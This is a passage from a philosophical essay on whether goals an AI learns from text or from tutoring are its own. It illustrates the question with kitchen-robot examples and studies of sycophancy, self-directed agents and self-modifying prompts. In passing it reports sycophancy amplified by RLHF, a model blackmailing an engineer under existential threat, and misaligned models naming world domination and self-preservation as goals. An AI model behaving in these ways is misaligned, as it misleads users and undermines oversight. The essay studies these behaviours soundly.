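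On Frankfurt's account, either both robots own the goal or neither does, because endorsing a desire is among the dispositions they share. The same is true on Westlund's account, since readiness to answer is also a disposition. A year of arguing with tutors may be an excellent way to acquire that readiness, but a robot that acquired it from text has it just as much.

Christman's test can give different verdicts on the two robots even though they would react identically to the same history, because their actual histories differ. Suppose both would object if they learned that somebody had hidden the case against their goal from them. If the developers had removed everything written in defence of messy kitchens from the text-trained robot's training text, only that robot would object to its own history. If instead the tutors had changed the subject whenever their robot asked why the hob mattered,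 only the tutored robot would object.

Mele's test is awkward to apply to language models because nearly all their training bypasses reflection. Text prediction and reinforcement learning from a tutor's scores both change a model's parameters without the model considering whether to accept the change. Early in pretraining, the model has no capacity for reflection to bypass, like a toddler learning to say thank you. When developers train a new goal into a finished model that can already weigh reasons, its position is closer to Beth's, whether they use documents or rewards. So the timing of the training may matter more than the route.

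A model can also take on a goal without any change to its parameters. It might read an argument for keeping hobs clean, or hear one from a housemate, think it over, and write a resolution in notes that it will consult the next day. The goal then passes through whatever capacity the model has for assessing reasons, and whether the argument came from text or a person matters little. The two historical accounts can therefore distinguish the robots, but the distinction depends on how each route was used.

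### One master or many voices

Participation might still be more likely than text to produce a good history, because it gives a learner practice in refusing, negotiating and giving reasons. A housemate who is told to clean the oven again can say that it isn't her turn, offer to do the fridge instead, and find out which reasons her housemates accept. Colas and colleagues want something similar for artificial agents. They think agents should learn critical thinking as children do and negotiate changes to their cultural models with others.

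However, an agent can be good at negotiating without being able to negotiate its own goals. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, had two language models bargain with, persuade and console simulated partners. The models did better when each exchange took the form of a tool call and they could still see their earlier reasoning. As a buyer, Qwen3.8-Flash raised its average margin from 0.51 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is halfway between the buyer's and seller's target prices and 1 is the buyer's target. In a separate set of social scenarios, it ended 78% of conversations itself, up from 52%. But the experimenters assigned every goal, so the model could walk away from a seller but could not decide whether it wanted the item.

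A tutor also has power over the learner, because the tutor chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success and gives praise. Colas and colleagues observe that human cultures attach quick rewards, such as grades, money and recognition, to goals whose benefits take years to appear. These rewards keep people motivated, but a student may end up working only for the grade. An AI's developer has more power than any parent, because the developer can restart the training, or run it several times and keep the copy that objects least.

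A large body of text, by contrast, contains many conflicting views, from etiquette manuals to memoirs by happily untidy artists and online arguments about housework. No single writer controls what the reader concludes. But the learner can't question the writers, and in Plato's *Phaedrus* Socrates complains that written words only repeat themselves when questioned. Somebody also selected the corpus, and Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents showed that a small addition can change a model's choices a great deal. An editor can therefore have a tutor's influence without ever meeting the learner.

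Two examples show why neither route is reliably better. An autodidact grew up on a remote farm with a large library and few visitors. She read arguments for and against tidiness, decided that people who share a kitchen owe each other a clean one, and still revises the details when she finds a better argument. An apprentice works in a restaurant where the chef watches him closely, corrects each mistake immediately, gives him harder jobs as he improves, and demands an explanation for every dirty pan. But when he asks why something matters, the chef sends him home without pay. After five years, he keeps his station immaculate and is horrified by the thought of leaving it dirty.

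The apprentice's training has all five features of participation, and the autodidact's reading has none of them. Yet the goal seems to be more the autodidact's own than the apprentice's. The apprentice endorses it wholeheartedly, so it would have to count as his own on Frankfurt's account. On Christman's account it probably doesn't, because fear stopped him from reflecting on what was happening to him. The chef also holds him to account but never answers to him, and the apprentice fails Westlund's test if his only defence of his habits is that the chef insists on them.

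Small changes to the story reverse the ranking. If a sect had stocked the autodidact's library with its own pamphlets, she might have read all of it without meeting an objection to the sect's views. If the chef had welcomed questions and sometimes changed the rules in response, the apprentice would have had the better education in self-government. This fits Laurin and Joussemet's findings on supportive and controlling parents.

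### What approval teaches

Language models are a real example of learners that become too eager to please. This tendency, called sycophancy, leads them to affirm what a user believes even when it is false or unwise. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence. Studies from 2025 found that models complied with illogical medical requests, in some cases every time, and took either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they heard. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. In a shared house, a sycophantic assistant would tell one person that the pan can wait until morning and the other that leaving it is outrageous.

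Training on human approval is part of the cause. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens in reinforcement learning from human preferences. They start from a standard result about the best response to a learned reward, provided the model also has to stay close to its original behaviour. Each answer's original probability gets multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, then

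odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(β(r_agree − r_correct))

Suppose a user is sure that soaking a cast-iron pan overnight is good for it, when soaking will make the pan rust. Before this training, the model agrees with the user 30% of the time. If agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting the user, then after it the model will agree about 54% of the time when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2. A model that originally agreed only 0.1% of the time would agree less than 1% of the time when β is 2. More generally, Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when a model stays confident of the facts whatever the user thinks.

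Because real answers vary in reward, the effect on sycophancy depends on how strong the optimization is. When optimization is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers receive more reward on average. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections receive more on average. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to the people who compared the answers, since optimization can amplify a preference for agreement but doesn't create it. In their experiments, gaps in reward between agreement and correction were common, and these gaps shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. They also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

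This is good evidence that approval can make a learner defer to the people it learns from, but weaker evidence against participation itself, because a fixed set of comparisons is enough to teach deference. If raters had favoured corrections by one unit, then under the same formula the model would agree about the cast-iron pan only about 5% of the time when β is 2. A tutor who rewards well-founded objections could therefore make a learner less deferential, as the more open-minded chef might have done.

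A sycophantic model doesn't satisfy Westlund's account just by responding to every challenge, because it responds by giving in, and answering for a commitment sometimes means keeping it. Defiance isn't a reliable sign of self-government either. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* proposes that AI agents' flattery and hostility are two strategies within the same relationship to users, with flattery the normal one and hostility the response to an existential threat. If that is right, a model that blackmails an engineer is no more independent than one that praises a bad rota.

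### Goals that agents choose for themselves

Researchers have also studied what language-model agents do without a user. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small model, set its own tasks, read and write files, and keep notes between runs. Left to itself, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for testing square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that these are common exercises in training data. When a user asked for something more original, the agent adjusted its next task, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it.

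The agent could also find and read the program it ran on. It correctly answered questions about "the agent" in those files, but failed when asked about itself. Under Frankfurt's account, this is a serious limitation, because an agent can hardly endorse its desires if it doesn't recognize which ones are its own.

Larger models choose more ambitious projects. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each three times. GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in all six of their runs. In one, o3 designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, with a "negative pheromone" to mark bad paths, and then looked for bugs in its code. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs philosophizing about its own nature. Other models varied more, and some ran experiments on themselves, such as trying to predict their next action. Szeider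 thinks these patterns probably reflect training data and architecture rather than self-awareness.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) report the richest behaviour so far in *Is this machine playing?* They put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and no assigned task. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue. The agents climbed hills, built towers, ran physics experiments, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to avoid repeating a subject.

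The model seems to affect the agents' range of activities more than the persona in their instructions, which described them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues removed that description from five further runs, shortened the other instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 kept the description and did far less. Five runs are too few, however, to rule out a modest effect of the persona.

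One agent came close to holding itself to account. It had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timings and realized that it had been catching objects before they had really left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had set the challenge or would have noticed the mistake. Most engineering definitions of autonomy require less than this, since the agent applied its own standard even though doing so lost it the record. But it was alone on the island, so we can't tell whether it would have defended that standard to anyone else. Cloos and colleagues don't claim to know what mechanism produced the behaviour.

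Games such as basketball are also a kind of cultural goal, and the agents must have brought them to the island from their training. They probably learned them mainly from text, although these models had also been through post-training. The agents are a little like the autodidact because they took up other people's practices with no tutor present. They then adapted those practices to a world with no balls or hoops.

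Models look worse in experiments that compare them with people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players choose one of six potions and try to work out its recipe. The 175 people explored widely, then took a surprise test on all the potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people while choosing their own goals, largely because they kept making potions they had already mastered, but they did much worse on the test. Most models repeated goals more than people did, and three of the five clearly preferred the easier potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception and learned nearly every recipe. Asking models to reason step by step or to act like human participants made little difference to the overall result.

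People also choose the easy potion again and again, and the models weren't rewarded for learning, so making that choice repeatedly isn't evidence that the choice is someone else's. Molinaro and colleagues also found that copies of the same model behaved much more alike than people do, but fifty runs of one model are more like one person playing fifty times and forgetting each game than like fifty people. Agents with separate memories may diverge. In *OpenLife* (2026), a group of long-running language-model agents developed distinct social roles, and one became the agent that others addressed most. But interaction didn't make them much more self-directed. They mostly reacted to people and to one another, and seldom started anything themselves.

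A more direct test of endorsement would let a model change its own values. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came close by letting six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tested its drafts in conversations, and decided when to stop. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts, whether Stroganov asked the models to improve themselves, make themselves happier or do whatever they liked.

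The models differed greatly in how critically they judged their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72% of its drafts and chose to stop in every run. GPT-4o rejected under 4%, and in one run it was still revising after 101 versions. It described one new draft as a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly replaced adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

The stable core doesn't establish that the models endorse those values on reflection. Stroganov measured what the prompts said, without testing whether the models acted on it, and the models had been through alignment training before they wrote anything. The indoctrinated apprentice, if invited to rewrite the kitchen rules, would probably write down the chef's. On Frankfurt's account, endorsing a value after being given the chance to drop it counts in favour of autonomy, but it can't show whether the agent acquired the value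 in an acceptable way.

Asking a model what it would do if it were free is even less informative. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports answers from models that further training had made broadly misaligned. When asked what goal they would pursue if no one controlled them, the models mentioned world domination, collecting all data and self-preservation. There is no good reason to think these answers show what the models wanted all along. The further training changed what they said about freedom along with their other answers, and realignment, as the title indicates, changed it again.

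### Having something at stake

Some philosophers would object that neither route can give an agent a goal of its own unless success and failure matter to the agent. In later work, Frankfurt wrote that someone who cares about a thing is vulnerable to loss if it goes badly and stands to benefit if it goes well. Philosophers in the enactive tradition, to which Di Paolo and De Jaegher belong, trace this vulnerability to being alive, because an organism has to keep itself going or die. A housemate who finds grease on the hob she scrubbed yesterday is annoyed, and she still has to cook there. On this view, the text-trained robot and the tutored robot lose nothing when the hob is greasy, and more text or tutoring wouldn't change that. A model that only plays a considerate housemate has no stake in the kitchen either.

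One reply is that an agent's stake in a goal doesn't have to be its own welfare. Someone who leaves firewood in a mountain hut for strangers may never find out whether they used it, but the goal is surely hers. Her stake is in whether they are warm. A robot could have a similar stake if it kept track of whether the next cook found the kitchen clean, rearranged its day when they hadn't, and gave up other goals to fix the problem. It could also have a position to lose, if its housemates might take the rota away from it. As with social grounding, this would depend on the robot taking part now, however it was trained.

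The objector can answer that the robot registers failure without minding it. The woman who stocked the hut would be upset to hear that somebody had frozen there, and perhaps that is what makes the stake hers. Comparing training routes won't show whether an AI could mind anything, because that is a question about sentience. People who think caring must involve feeling may deny that either of the identical robots is autonomous, however well it behaves, while those who think the right pattern of priorities and responses is enough could accept either one.

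Developers could try to settle whether a goal is an AI's own by giving the AI a stake in its own survival, but the blackmail tests suggest that this would be unwise. The kitchen goal doesn't require such a stake either. A robot that wants the next cook to find a clean hob can hand the job to its replacement without giving up the goal, as long as the replacement cleans.
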